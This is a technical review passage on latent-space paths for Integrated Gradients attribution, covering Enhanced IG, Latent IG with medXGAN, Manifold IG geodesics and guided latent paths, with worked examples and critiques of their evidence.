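Models that give smoother transitions tend to reconstruct images less accurately. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error between an image and its reconstruction was 0.0028 for the plain autoencoder of Chadebec and colleagues and 0.0162 for the VAE. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these correspond to typical errors of about 5% and 13% of the full range. A VAE variant whose penalty can be given a smaller weight reached 0.0036. The difference between the plain autoencoder and the VAE was smaller for photographs of faces, with errors of 0.0070 and 0.0098.

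The error measure affects what the copies look like. Suppose a code is too short to record whether a bar is at the fourth or the fifth pixel, and both are equally likely. If the decoder always draws the bar at the fourth pixel, its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. If it draws both pixels at half brightness, the error is always ¼ + ¼ = ½. Training on squared error therefore favours the average of the possibilities, which is why VAEs trained this way produce blurred images.

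The autoencoders in latent diffusion models avoid the blur with two extra training signals, as Luhman and Luhman describe. One measures how much the original and the copy differ in the features that an image-recognition network computes for them, and the other comes from a network trained to tell copies from originals. The copies are sharp, but their details can be wrong. For example, the copy of a patch of grass may have different blades that look just as real.

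The autoencoder discards details that people cannot perceive, which Luhman and Luhman regard as an advantage. This is less clearly an advantage for attribution, because a classifier can respond to such details, as adversarial changes show. Replacing a photograph with its reconstruction may remove part of what the classifier was using.

Reconstructions are worst for unusual images. Dravid and colleagues show scans that are zoomed in much further than most of the training data, and the reconstructions keep some of the structure but miss many details. This is a problem because a doctor might well want an explanation for such a scan.

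The decoded path runs from D(E(b)) to D(E(x)), so the reconstruction gap occurs at both the baseline and the input. A generator trained only on photographs may not reproduce a black image accurately. How the gap affects completeness depends on how a method treats the two endpoints.

### What "on the manifold" means for a decoded image

Every image on a decoded path is, by construction, on the decoder's manifold, the set of images that the decoder can produce, however strange the image looks. This set can include halfway digits, superimposed objects and black rectangles, and it leaves out any photograph that the decoder cannot reproduce exactly. An extreme case is a decoder that has one code entry per pixel and copies the code into the image. Its manifold contains every possible image, including every pixel blend.

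For attribution, it matters more whether the images resemble those the classifier was trained on. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures this indirectly. It compares an Inception network's activations on two sets of images, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. For reconstructions of CIFAR-10 test images, without any interpolation, Chadebec and colleagues measured an FID of 219 with the VAE and 42 with the plain autoencoder. The VAE had smoother transitions, but its images were much less like photographs by this measure. On faces the two models were about equal, with values of 49 and 51.

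A generative model's estimate of an image's probability does not reliably identify unnatural images. Daniel and Tamar confirmed an earlier finding that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Their adversarially trained VAE ranked the two sets correctly, so not every VAE fails this way.

White suggests staying close to the codes of real images. One encodes a large collection of pictures that the model did not see in training, then moves between neighbouring codes. Such a path visits regions where the decoder has at least had to handle real photographs. But the steps are short only where the collection is dense, and a black baseline may have no close neighbours in it.

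## Straight latent paths: Enhanced and Latent Integrated Gradients

The first methods to apply Integrated Gradients (IG) in a latent space used the simplest path, a straight line between two latent codes. Jha and colleagues developed one for genetics, and Dravid and colleagues developed another for medical scans. Both groups also replaced the usual baseline of zeros, so an improvement over ordinary IG could come from the new path, the new baseline or both.

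### Four paths through genetic data

In splicing, a cell cuts some stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the remaining ones, called exons. A brain cell may keep an exon that a liver cell skips. Jha and colleagues trained a network to predict this choice from 1,357 features of the sequence around an exon, such as the exon's length and the presence of short patterns where regulating proteins bind. A baseline of zeros makes little sense here because no exon has a length of 0.

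The network begins with the encoder of an autoencoder, and further layers make the prediction from the latent code. The encoder is therefore part of the model being explained. Enhanced IG, as the researchers call their method, computes gradients with respect to the original features along one of four paths:

- **Straight line in the original space.** This is ordinary IG.
- **Neighbour path in the original space.** As in the Parkinson's study, straight segments join a chain of similar training examples between the baseline and the input.
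- **Straight line in the latent space.** This is the decoded path between the codes of the baseline and the input.
- **Neighbour path in the latent space.** The method builds the chain from distances between codes and decodes the result.

Enhanced IG closes the reconstruction gap by adding a straight segment at each end of a decoded path. The reconstructed baseline is b̂ = D(E(b)), and the reconstructed input is x̂ = D(E(x)). The full path runs from b to b̂, along the decoded points to x̂, and then to x. Only the middle part uses the latent code, since the two end segments are linear interpolations in the original space.

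A latent path also depends on which autoencoder is used. To see how much, the researchers trained several and compared the distances between the same examples in each latent space. The rank correlations between these sets of distances ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. These correlations suggest that the codes are fairly stable, but the comparison does not test the attributions computed from them.

Enhanced IG also offers several baselines. One, confusingly named "encoded zero", is the decoder's output for a code of all zeros, which the researchers treat as an average example. The others come from a reference class that the user chooses. They can be random members, members near the class median, cluster centres, or members close to the input.

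The last component is a significance test. IG explains one example at a time, whereas a biologist usually wants to know which features matter for a whole class. For each feature, a one-sided t-test compares how highly its attributions rank in examples of the class and in a random sample of similar size, with a correction for the number of features tested. When the researchers compared two random groups, no feature was significant.

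The test finds only features that matter more for one class than for examples in general. A feature that the network relies on equally for every example can fail the test even if its attribution is large each time.

### Fives, threes and too few comparisons

Jha and colleagues first demonstrated the method on handwritten digits, with a network built on the encoder of a VAE. They explained 300 images of fives, using a median three as the baseline and a straight path in latent space. The average map had positive attributions at the upper left, where a five has a stroke and a three does not, and negative ones at the upper right and lower left, where ink counted against a five. The significance test removed the weaker attributions and left a cleaner map.

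They then trained new networks to tell fives from one other digit at a time, using only the pixels that had passed the test. These were 8 to 20% of the 784 pixels, or roughly 63 to 157. Accuracy was between 0.00 and 1.44% lower than with every pixel.

This result supports the pixel-selection procedure as a whole, but it does not show that the latent path helped, because the researchers did not repeat the selection with a straight pixel path. Many different selections would probably work anyway, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, as the researchers point out.

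For fives and threes, the significant pixels reached high accuracy sooner than random ones did. But some pixels are black in almost every image, so a random selection includes pixels that carry little information. A harder test would compare the significant pixels with those that differ most between the average five and the average three, which can be found without a network.

In the digit study's one comparison between paths, the researchers applied a straight pixel path to a convolutional network without an autoencoder and a straight latent path to another network that contained one. They judged that the latent path's map arguably did better at showing where ink should be absent, but the difference may come from the networks rather than the paths.

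### What changed the splicing results

The splicing study is more informative because it varied path and baseline separately. The researchers looked for features that distinguish exons with a particular pattern of use in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, from "constitutive" exons, which every tissue includes. They grouped closely related features into 781 meta-features and counted how many passed the test.

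| Baseline | Straight line in the original space | The other three paths |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 488 (neighbours, original space), 85 (straight, latent), 24 (neighbours, latent) |
| Encoded zero | 73 | 354 to 534 |
| Median constitutive exons | 621 | similar numbers |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the paper that the path matters. With the baseline held fixed, every alternative path yielded more features than the straight line. But replacing the zero baseline with real constitutive exons had an even larger effect, raising the straight line's count from 0 to 621. With that better baseline, the choice of path made little difference.

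Even in the first row, a new path partly acts as a new baseline. Attributions add up over consecutive parts of a path, so for the straight latent path

Aᵢ(b → x) = Aᵢ(b → b̂) + Aᵢ(b̂ → x̂) + Aᵢ(x̂ → x)

If the autoencoder cannot reproduce a row of zeros, b̂ will look more like a real exon. The middle term is then the attribution from a plausible baseline, which ordinary IG from zero does not compute. The neighbour path in the original space similarly jumps from the zeros to a real exon and continues from there.

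One could separate the two effects by running a straight line from b̂. A straight line from the encoded-zero baseline comes close to this, because that baseline is also a decoded point. It yielded 73 meta-features, close to the 85 from the latent path from zero. But the other paths from encoded zero yielded at least 354, so the baseline is not the only factor.

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that finding more features isn't necessarily better, because nobody has a complete list of the true ones. The counts also don't fit the reasoning behind the method, since the neighbour path in the latent space should stay closest to the data, but from the zero baseline it found the fewest features of the three alternatives.

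The researchers therefore checked the quality of the features in two ways. First, they predicted splicing from the selected meta-features alone. Accuracy stopped improving at about 70 to 100 meta-features, and every combination of path and baseline that had found more than that did about equally well, so this test cannot rank the paths.

The other check was whether the selected features included those known to regulate splicing in the brain. With the median baseline, Enhanced IG recovered these features better than Deep SHAP, an attribution method that measures each feature's contribution against a set of background examples. This was true for both the straight line in the original space and the straight latent path. With the encoded-zero baseline, Enhanced IG did about as well as Deep SHAP. The results therefore differed more by baseline than by path.

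The median baseline had an advantage because the researchers had chosen the known features by comparing brain exons with constitutive exons, the same contrast that this baseline creates. But that does not explain the lead over Deep SHAP, which used 1,000 constitutive exons as its background.

Jha and colleagues recommend the straight latent path among their alternatives because it gave the most consistent results across baselines and needs less computation than a search through neighbours. They also applied the framework to the liver, where it pointed to the protein A1CF as a regulator of splicing. Experiments on mice without the A1CF gene and data on where the protein binds supported this finding. The search used all four paths and two baselines, so the result is a success for the framework as a whole.

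### A healthy version of the same scan

Dravid and colleagues used a latent code to show how a scan would look to the classifier if the patient were healthy. The code of their generative adversarial network, medXGAN, has one part for anatomy, z₁, and another for disease, z₂, which is zero for a healthy scan.

The generator learns this division using the classifier being explained, whose weights stay fixed. The generator receives a random z₁ and a z₂ that is either zero or random, and training penalises it when the classifier does not assign the resulting image to the intended class. So z₂ comes to control the features that lead this classifier to label a scan as diseased, which may differ from those a doctor would look for.

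To explain a real scan, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Search for the scan's codes, z₁ and z₂.
2. Keep z₁ and set z₂ to zero. The generator G then produces a healthy version with the same anatomy, which serves as the baseline.
3. Increase the disease part gradually from zero to z₂, decode each step, and average the classifier's gradients over the decoded images.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the diseased and healthy images.

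The result is called Latent Integrated Gradients, or Latent IG:

LIGᵢ = [Gᵢ(z₁, z₂) − Gᵢ(z₁, 0)] · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(G(z₁, αz₂)) dα

This has the same form as ordinary IG, with the pixel difference outside the integral. Moving the difference outside is valid when every pixel changes at a constant rate. Decoded pixels generally don't, so the attributions may not sum to the change in score.

The formula also uses only the generator's version of the scan, not the real scan. Generated images seem to be easier to classify than real ones. The classifier was right about 85.2% of real brain scans but agreed with the intended class for 99.2% of generated ones. For chest X-rays, the figures were 75.0% and 93.7%. The researchers see this as a sign that the generator has captured the features the classifier uses. The gap also suggests that generated scans show those features more clearly than real scans do.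 If so, gradients computed on generated scans may not apply to a patient's own scan.

Dravid and colleagues compared Latent IG with ordinary IG, which blended pixels starting from a black image, on 64 × 64-pixel brain scans that contained tumours. On average, Latent IG gave non-zero attributions to 0.21 ± 0.09 times as many pixels as ordinary IG, or about a fifth. In the examples they show, its maps were concentrated around the tumour and had fewer stray edges.

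The paper tests whether highlighted pixels affect the classifier, but it does so for the plain difference between the healthy and diseased images. Replacing the pixels highlighted by that difference with the scan's average intensity lowered the classifier's output for disease by 0.97 on brain scans and 0.91 on chest X-rays. For pixels chosen by Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, the output fell by 0.89 and 0.83. The difference image uses no gradients or path, so these results don't show whether the pixels Latent IG highlights affect the classifier.

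### Why a fifth of the pixels proves little

Latent IG differed from ordinary IG in both baseline and path, and the baseline alone can produce a large drop in marked pixels. Take a row of four pixels in which the third shows a tumour:

scan: (0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4)

healthy version: (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4)

Let the classifier be f = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ + x₃ + 0.1x₄. For a linear function, a pixel's attribution is its weight times the change in its value, whatever the path. With a black baseline, the attributions are (0.04, −0.04, 0.9, 0.04), so all four pixels are marked. With the healthy baseline, they are (0, 0, 0.5, 0), so changing the baseline alone reduces the number of marked pixels from four to one.

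On a straight pixel path, if a healthy baseline differs from the scan only at the diseased pixels, IG gives all other pixels exactly zero, whatever the classifier. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. The same effect hides the black parts of a killer whale under a black baseline, but here the researchers want it.

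In this setting, the latent path may not differ much from a pixel blend. If raising z₂ only makes the tumour brighter, every pixel changes in proportion and the two paths are identical. They differ when the tumour grows or changes shape as z₂ rises. The closer the healthy version is to the scan, the less the choice of path can affect the attribution.

Dravid and colleagues would have needed a third set of maps, made by blending pixels from the healthy version to the diseased one, to measure the path's contribution. Geiger and colleagues made very similar maps. They encoded a scan with a VAE, adjusted the code until the classifier was confident that the decoded image was healthy, and used that image as the baseline for ordinary IG. They used brain scans, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, and pressure recordings of swallowing, in which disease can appear as missing pressure.

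They also report results for "Latent IG", but their version follows a straight pixel line between two decoded images, so it doesn't test a latent path. It differs from their own method only in replacing the real scan with its reconstruction. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when an attribution map better picks out the region that specialists had marked.

| Baseline and endpoint, joined by a straight pixel line | Swallowing | Chest X-ray | Brain |
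|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros to real scan | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Decoded healthy version to real scan | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Decoded healthy version to reconstructed scan | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The healthy baseline improved the maps for swallowing and brain scans without any latent path, and made almost no difference for chest X-rays. Replacing the scan with its reconstruction made the maps worse on all three data sets, and on brain scans the score fell by two thirds. This drop probably depends on the quality of the decoder, and a better generator might reduce it, but any method that explains a reconstruction instead of the image itself may have the same problem.

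In a further experiment, Geiger and colleagues isolated the baseline's effect more cleanly by inserting tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans and training a classifier to detect them. The original scan was therefore the exact healthy version. As they moved the baseline in stages from the original scan, through their generated versions, to a black image, the maps gradually became worse. This fits a bound that they prove for classifiers whose gradients change smoothly. The map's error, compared with the map from a perfect healthy baseline, is at most a constant times the distance between the two baselines. Because this is an upper bound, it does not guarantee that a closer baseline gives a better map.

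Their results also show that the gradients contribute something beyond the choice of baseline. On brain scans, the plain difference between the scan and its VAE-generated healthy version scored 0.16, while IG with that version as the baseline scored 0.45. For swallowing, the two scored about the same, at 0.33 and 0.32.

Even if the latent path were the reason Latent IG marks fewer pixels, they could be the wrong ones. A map that marked one random pixel would mark even fewer. A healthy baseline can also hide something that the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier responds both to tumours and to a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. The generator can produce the required change in the classifier's output by adding or removing tumours, without changing the label. The label is then the same in both versions of the scan, so Latent IG gives it no attribution, although a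 user would want to know that the classifier uses it.

Agreement with a region marked by specialists has the same weakness, because the classifier may rely on something outside that region. Geiger and colleagues set all attributions outside the marked region to zero and then removed the top-ranked pixels. The classifier's confidence did not fall consistently faster than when they used other maps to rank the pixels. They could not tell whether the classifier was using information from elsewhere in the image or reacting to the damage caused by removing pixels.

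### Latent IG without access to gradients

*Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) adapts Latent IG to classifiers that return only an output, such as those behind a commercial interface. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image with a content code, typically of 512 numbers, and a noise code as large as the image for fine details. Together they reproduce a photograph almost exactly, so the path ends much closer to the image being explained than medXGAN's does.

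The method starts from a single photograph to find a direction in the content code that changes the classifier's decision. It makes many small changes to the photograph's code, decodes the results, and records the classifier's outputs and how different each image looks. A small network learns to predict both from the code, and its gradient gives the direction. For faces from CelebA-HQ, a direction found this way changed the classifier's decision about age in 96.0% of photographs and about smiling in 97.5%. For five findings on chest X-rays, the rates were between 75% and 91%.

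The baseline is the image at which the classifier's probability has fallen to about zero along this direction. For m images y₁, …, yₘ on the path, Sobieski and Biecek then replace the gradient with a ratio of differences:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)/(m − 1) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ⁻¹ [f(yₖ₊₁) − f(yₖ)] / [yₖ₊₁,ᵢ − yₖ,ᵢ]

If a pixel does not change during a step, that step contributes zero.

This ratio is a poor substitute for a partial derivative, because its numerator is the change in the score caused by all the pixels together. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let both pixels rise from 0 to 1 in two equal steps. The score goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Each pixel gets an attribution of ½ · (0.5/0.5 + 0.5/0.5) = 1, although the second pixel has no effect on the score.

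Any pixel that changes at a constant rate receives the full difference f(x) − f(b), regardless of its influence. Pixels on a decoded path change at uneven rates, so values vary across the map, but this variation reflects when each pixel changes relative to the score. The map cannot distinguish two pixels that change in the same way, even if the classifier ignores one of them.

The same calculation may explain why Sobieski and Biecek got a meaningless map when they used this formula with a straight line from a black image. On a straight line, every pixel changes at a constant rate, so all pixels that are not black should get the same attribution. Sobieski and Biecek concluded that standard IG does not convert easily to a setting without gradients. When they used a decoded path on a smiling face, the map emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose.

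Their numerical tests used 128 images for each task and compared the method only with the plain difference between the photograph and its altered version. The method scored better on three measures of how concise a map is, such as how concentrated the attributions are on a few pixels. Like the pixel count for medXGAN, these measures do not test whether the classifier depends on the pixels that remain in the map.

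## Shortest and gradient-guided latent paths

Evenly spaced points on a straight latent path may not decode to evenly spaced images. Suppose a code has a single entry z and the decoder returns two pixels, D(z) = (z, z²). The codes 0, 0.5 and 1 decode to (0, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1). Both steps are 0.5 long in latent space, but in pixel space the first is 0.56 long and the second 0.90. Manifold IG, developed by Zaher and colleagues, measures each step by how much it changes the image and looks for the shortest path between the two endpoint codes under that measure.

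Distances between latent codes can also misrepresent which images are similar. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) plots the codes of handwritten zeros and ones. In the plot, a zero lies close to a one across the class boundary and much further from another zero. But if distance is measured by how much the image has to change along the way, the two zeros are closer.

The layout of the latent space is also partly arbitrary. In *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, Hauberg (2018) imagines rotating each code in a VAE's latent space about the centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Codes at distance 0.5 turn by 57°, and codes at distance 1 don't move. The rotated codes still follow the standard normal distribution, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images, so the two versions are equally good VAEs. But a straight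 line in one is a curve in the other, so a method like Enhanced IG could give different attributions in the two. This seems the best argument for choosing a path by its images instead of its coordinates.

### Measuring steps in pixels

The decoder's Jacobian J supplies the measure. A small step δ in the code changes the image by about Jδ, and the squared length of that change is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ = δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀJ

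The metric G has one row and one column per code entry, and each number in it is the dot product of two columns of J. G varies from code to code. For example, if D(z) = (z, z²), J has the single column (1, 2z), so G = 1 + 4z². A tiny step at z = 1 therefore changes the image √5 ≈ 2.24 times as much as the same step at z = 0.

Adding up these changes along a latent path z(t) gives the length of the decoded path:

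L = ∫₀¹ √(z′ᵀGz′) dt

The shortest path between two codes is the geodesic. To find it, Zaher and colleagues minimise a related quantity, the energy:

E = ½ ∫₀¹ z′ᵀGz′ dt

L² is never more than 2E, and the two are equal only when the image changes at a constant speed. The path with the least energy is therefore the shortest path, traversed at constant speed.

A computer replaces the path with a chain of T steps, each lasting δt = 1/T, and computes

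E ≈ ½ Σᵢ (1/δt) · ‖D(zᵢ₊₁) − D(zᵢ)‖²

For such a chain, minimising the length itself goes wrong. Laine (2018), in *Feature-Based Metrics for Exploring the Latent Space of Generative Models*, points out that the shortest chain bunches all its points at the two ends and crosses the gap in one jump, which ignores the decoder's surface altogether. The two-pixel decoder shows this with a chain of two steps from z = 0 to z = 1:

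| Middle code | First step | Second step | Total length | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.46 | 1.125 |
| 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.45 | 1.055 |

The bunched chain in the first row has the smallest length and the largest energy. The energy is smallest when the middle code is about 0.63, where the two steps are nearly equal.

### The algorithm and its cost

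Zaher and colleagues adapted their search from *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*. It works as follows:

1. Encode the baseline and the input, and place T − 1 codes at equal distances on the straight line between them.
2. Decode every code.
3. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to each code between the two ends.
4. Move each of these codes against its gradient, with a step small enough that the energy falls.
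5. Repeat from step 2 until the sum of the squared gradients changes by no more than 0.1% between rounds, or for at most 300 rounds.

The gradient in step 3 is

∂E/∂zᵢ = −(1/δt) · J(zᵢ)ᵀ [D(zᵢ₊₁) − 2D(zᵢ) + D(zᵢ₋₁)]

The bracketed term is twice the difference between the average of an image's two neighbours and the image itself. So each round moves every image towards the pixel average of its neighbours, and Jᵀ keeps only the part of this move that a small change in the latent code can produce.

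In the two-pixel example, the middle code starts at 0.5. Its neighbours' images average (0.5, 0.5) and its own image is (0.5, 0.25), so the bracket, which is twice the difference, is (0, 0.5). The column of J is (1, 1) and δt is ½, so the gradient is −2 · 0.5 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, the code moves to 0.6 and the energy falls from 1.125 to 1.059. The next gradient is −0.27, which moves the code to 0.627. Zaher and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because without the sign the first step would move the code to 0.4 and raise the energy.

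Once the search ends, Manifold IG decodes the final codes and applies the usual path formula.

The search takes a lot of computation. In these experiments an image has 110,592 values and a code has 9,216, so J has about a billion entries. A single backward pass through the decoder gives the product of Jᵀ and the bracket, so the method never has to write J out. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* saves more time by using the encoder's Jacobian instead, but Zaher and colleagues found that accurate geodesics require the decoder's. Running a 50-step path for the full 300 rounds therefore takes 14,700 backward passes through the decoder, not counting the work of computing the classifier's gradients.

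Zaher and colleagues attribute the added complexity to training the VAE and searching for geodesics, but give no timings. Kim and colleagues, who developed a rival method, measured about 47 seconds per pet photograph for Manifold IG and 1 second for ordinary IG. Their version of Manifold IG ran only two rounds of the search, so the path may have stayed close to the straight latent line it started from.

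Evening out the steps does not by itself change the attributions. The code in the example has one entry, so every direct path from z = 0 to z = 1 passes through the same images along the curve (t, t²). With enough steps, this curve gives attributions of 1/3 and 2/3 for the product of two pixels, however the steps are spaced. Manifold IG can produce different attributions only when the code has at least two entries and the geodesic passes through different images.

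### When the shortest path takes another route

The one-pixel bar with a second code entry for brightness is an example. Sliding a bar of brightness s by one pixel changes two pixels by s each, a distance of s√2. Sliding it from the second pixel to the sixth at full brightness (s = 1) therefore has a length of 4√2 ≈ 5.66. The shortest path dims the bar to black (length 1), moves it while it is invisible (length 0), and brightens it at the sixth pixel (length 1), for a total length of 2. The straight latent path slides the bar at full brightness, which is closer to what a person would draw.

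Laine explains why this can happen with any decoder. If a path could pass through any image, the least-energy path would be the pixel blend, so the least-energy path on the decoder's surface is as close to a pixel blend as the decoder can produce. In Laine's test with a GAN trained on face photographs, the images in the middle of such paths did lose contrast. Measuring distance by the activity in a VGG network gave paths that passed through dark images instead. The dark images disappeared when Laine rescaled every image to the same brightness and contrast before measuring. This correction doesn't work with a black baseline, which has no contrast to rescale.

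Regions of the latent space that correspond to no training image cause a related problem. Hauberg fitted a smooth decoder to points on a circle, using kernel regression instead of a neural network. Away from the data the decoder's output hardly changed, so movement there added almost nothing to a path's length. The shortest paths therefore left the circle to cross these regions, which Hauberg calls "teleports". With a decoder that extrapolated linearly, the paths went almost straight across. Even unlimited noise-free data would not have helped, because the problem came from how the decoder behaved where there were no data.

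Arvanitidis and colleagues discourage such shortcuts by adding a second term to the metric:

G = JᵀJ + JσᵀJσ

Here Jσ is the Jacobian of the decoder's uncertainty about each pixel. An ordinary network estimates this uncertainty poorly far from its training data, so the researchers built one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training codes. The shortest paths then tend to stay near the data. When they grouped the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 2 by distance, agreement with the true labels was 94% with this metric and 78% with straight-line distance.

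Zaher and colleagues use JᵀJ alone, so their energy measures how much the pixels change and has no term to keep the path near the codes of real photographs. A plain pixel blend also changes at a constant rate and covers a shorter distance than the geodesic, though they describe the geodesic as the smoothest transition between two images.

How far geodesics differ from straight latent lines depends on the model. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* trained a VAE on points from a saddle-shaped surface and found a geodesic about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line. Geodesics and straight lines were close in its tests on faces and house numbers. In *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Michelis and Becker (2021) tested a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space, trained on handwritten digits. They took a straight step from each of 1,000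 random codes in the direction in which the image changes fastest, then searched for a shorter route between the same two points. The routes they found were 10% shorter on average, but the reduction varied widely across the latent space.

Zaher and colleagues found that the two kinds of path nearly coincided in one of their examples. Manifold IG and Enhanced IG gave similar maps for the image, which the researchers attribute to low curvature between its latent code and the baseline's. In such cases, searching for the shortest path adds computation but changes the map little.

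### From black to a dog

Zaher and colleagues used photographs of pets from 37 breeds and flowers from 102 categories. Ordinary IG usually starts from an all-black or all-white image, but their VAE could not reproduce either one. They added all-black and all-white images to the VAE's training data so that they could compare their method fairly with IG.

They then passed every photograph through the VAE and trained their classifiers on the reconstructions, with the original labels. Because the classifiers learned from images with the VAE's particular flaws, a decoded image is less likely to fall outside their training distribution. However, the classifiers in these experiments were built for the purpose, and this advantage does not extend to existing classifiers trained on photographs.

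Adding black images makes the baseline decodable but does not determine which images should lie between it and an image of a dog. The most familiar natural transition is a dark room gradually getting brighter. The dimmed copies used in ordinary IG already imitate this fairly well, except when they are very dark.

If a decoder could produce every dimmed copy of a dog image, the geodesic from black to that image would be the path of ordinary IG. The straight line is the shortest path between two points in pixel space, so if the whole line lies on the decoder's surface, it is also the shortest path on that surface. The same is true in the bar example. A straight latent path from black may move the bar as it brightens, but the geodesic changes the bar's position while it is still invisible and then brightens it at its final position, as a pixel blend does.

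Apart from reconstruction errors and an imperfect search, Manifold IG differs from ordinary IG only where the VAE cannot produce darkened images of dogs. This VAE learned from photographs and from solid black and solid white images, with probably very little in between, so the images it decodes between black and a dog depend on how it fills that gap.

In Zaher and colleagues' example, the area around the dog's nose appears first and the rest of the face follows. They take this as a sign that neighbouring pixels develop together, whereas the pixel blend scales every pixel alike. That is a fair description of the difference, but it is hard to call their path more natural on this basis, because a nose surrounded by darkness is a less common sight than a dimly lit dog.

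The classifier's score also rises gradually on this path, whereas on the pixel blend it rises sharply at first and then stays flat. The gradual rise could well reduce the noise from saturation. It happens because the features that identify the class appear late, so any path that delayed them might have the same effect, even without a generative model.

One could check this by adding randomly dimmed photographs to the VAE's training data. The retrained VAE's geodesics from black should then be closer to the path of ordinary IG. If the maps also became noisier, the earlier improvement would have come from the original VAE's inability to dim a photograph.

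### Letting the classifier choose the order

The geodesic in Manifold IG depends on the decoder and the two endpoints, so the path is the same whichever class one wants to explain. A metric can also take account of a classifier. Michelis and Becker measured distance by the change in a digit classifier's output instead of the change in pixels. If C is the Jacobian of that output with respect to the pixels, the metric becomes

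G = JᵀCᵀCJ

Between the same two endpoints, the path under this metric skipped several of the digits that the pixel-based geodesic had passed through. Changes that don't affect the classifier's output add no length to a path under such a metric, much as in Geodesic IG, so the images along the path are even less guaranteed to look natural.

Kim and colleagues bring in the classifier differently. Their Manifold-Aligned Guided IG applies the rule of Guided IG, which moves the least sensitive pixels first, to the entries of a latent code:

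1. Encode the baseline and the input, and start at the baseline's code.
2. Decode the current code into an image.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each code entry. By the chain rule, this is Jᵀ times the gradient for the pixels.
4. Select the fraction q of entries with the smallest absolute gradients.
5. Move only those entries towards the input's code, by a share η of the distance that remains.
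6. Repeat from step 2 until the allotted steps run out.
7. Along the resulting series of images, multiply each pixel's gradient by its movement and add up the products.

The real baseline and the real input replace the first and last decoded images. Kim and colleagues use 200 steps and a q of 5%. The Stable Diffusion autoencoder, which they also tried, encodes a 256 by 256 image as 4,096 numbers, so each step would move about 205 of them.

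A small decoder shows one step in numbers. Let z₁ control two background pixels and z₂ an object pixel that also catches some light from the background:

D(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₁, z₂(1 + z₁)/2)

The baseline's code is (0, 0), which decodes to black, and the input's code is (1, 1), which decodes to (1, 1, 1). Let the classifier be f = 0.1x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.8x₃.

At the baseline, raising z₁ changes the three pixels at the rates (1, 1, 0), and raising z₂ changes them at the rates (0, 0, 0.5). The gradient for z₁ is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the gradient for z₂ is 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4. With q = ½, only z₁ moves, and with η = ½, it goes from 0 to 0.5. The image becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0). The pixels receive 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05, −0.05 · 0.5 = −0.025 and 0, which add up to 0.025, the increase in the score.

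At the next step the gradient for z₁ is still 0.05, and the one for z₂ has grown to 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.6, so z₁ moves again, and z₂ is never selected. Unlike Guided IG, the published pseudocode does not exclude entries that have reached their targets, so here it would leave the object black until the final step sets the whole image to the input. This jump does no harm because the classifier is linear. With a real classifier, one long jump would make the sum a poor approximation of the integral, but a real network's gradients change along the way, so other entries may well be selected before the end.

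Kim and colleagues intend the object to appear late in the path, so that the classifier's gradients count most when the object is fully formed. In their examples, the method restores the background first and the object last, and the large gradients appear close to the finished photograph. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the classifier's confidence averaged about 0.05 over the path, so most of its rise must come near the end. With ordinary IG, most of the rise tends to come among the darkest images.

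### Small gradients in the code, large ones in the pixels

The selection rule can still allow the noise it is meant to avoid. If the two background pixels in the example had weights of 0.5 and −0.5, their contributions to the gradient for z₁ would cancel, so that gradient would be 0 and z₁ would move first. By the time z₁ reached its target, the two pixels would have attributions of 0.5 and −0.5. Guided IG selects pixels by their individual gradients, so in a larger image it would postpone both if enough other pixels had smaller gradients. The latent version uses only the combined effect of each code entry, so it can select a movement that leaves the score unchanged but still gives many pixels nonzero attributions.

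The rule also depends on the axes of the code. If the code in the original example is rotated by 45°, each new entry mixes background and object equally. The two gradients, 0.05 and 0.4, become 0.32 and 0.25 in size, and no entry moves the background alone. The standard bell curve is unchanged by rotation, so it gives no reason to prefer the original axes. The straight latent path and the geodesic pass through the same images with either set of axes, but the guided path may pass through different ones.

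### The perfect autoencoder

Kim and colleagues assume a perfect autoencoder to show that their path stays on the data manifold. The decoder must reconstruct every image on the manifold exactly from its code, and it must produce no images outside the manifold. It must also be smooth, with a Jacobian whose columns are linearly independent at every code. Any continuous path through the latent space then decodes to a path on the data manifold.

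The second condition rules out separate manifolds for different classes, although some of the evidence supports them. The latent space is connected, and a continuous decoder maps a connected space to a connected set of images. The condition also requires a black baseline to lie on the manifold, because otherwise the decoder could not produce it.

Assuming a perfect autoencoder doesn't favour the guided path either, because the straight latent path of Enhanced IG and the geodesic of Manifold IG would also stay on the manifold. The reason to let the classifier determine the order has to come from the noise in its gradients.

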